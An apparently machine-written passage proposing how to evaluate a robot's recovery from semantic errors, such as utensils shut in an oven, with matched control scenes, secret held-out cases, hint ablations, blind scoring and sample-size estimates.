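A fair test of the oven case could have two versions. In the first, the robot would have a counter full of utensils, a jammed drawer and an oven, and the researchers would record where it puts things. In the second, the robot would have already shut the utensils in the oven and have a record of doing so, and the researchers would ask it to finish putting everything away. They would never mention that the oven is the wrong place for utensils. Before training, they would remove recordings of anyone taking misplaced objects out of appliances but keep recordings of opening ovens and picking up spatulas, so that the robot has practiced the separate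 movements.

The test needs scenes that look similar but call for a different response. For example, the robot should leave a baking tray in the oven. Without such scenes, a robot that had learned to empty every oven would get full marks. The researchers should also use many other misplaced objects, such as a wallet in a washing machine or ice cream in a cupboard. They should keep these secret until the test, because developers could easily train a robot to handle a known case like a spatula in an oven.

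Giving the robot hints would show where recovery fails. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20% of trials without help, 30% when someone points out that the utensils are in the wrong place, and 80% when someone tells it each step. Failure to notice the error would account for only 10 points, and most of the loss would come from choosing the correction or turning it into commands that the low-level policy can follow. If that first hint alone raised success to 80%, the main problem would be noticing the error.

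If a robot putting away utensils finds the drawer stuck, several outcomes should count as success, including freeing the drawer or leaving the utensils on the counter and telling someone. Tearing off the drawer handle or putting the gripper in a hot oven should count as a failure, even if the spatula ends up in the right place. Human judges should score the attempts without knowing which model they are watching.

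To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 20% to 40%, the researchers would need about 80 trials of each version, preferably in many different kitchens. Many of the robot experiments on recovery have used 20 or fewer trials per task. They would also need ordinary runs in which nothing is wrong. If semantic errors occur in 1% of runs and the robot corrects half of them, its overall success rate rises by half a percentage point, but undoing correct work in 0.5% of the other runs would cancel that gain. To show with 95% confidence that the robot spoils fewer than 0.5% of ordinary runs, the researchers would need about 600 of them with none spoiled.
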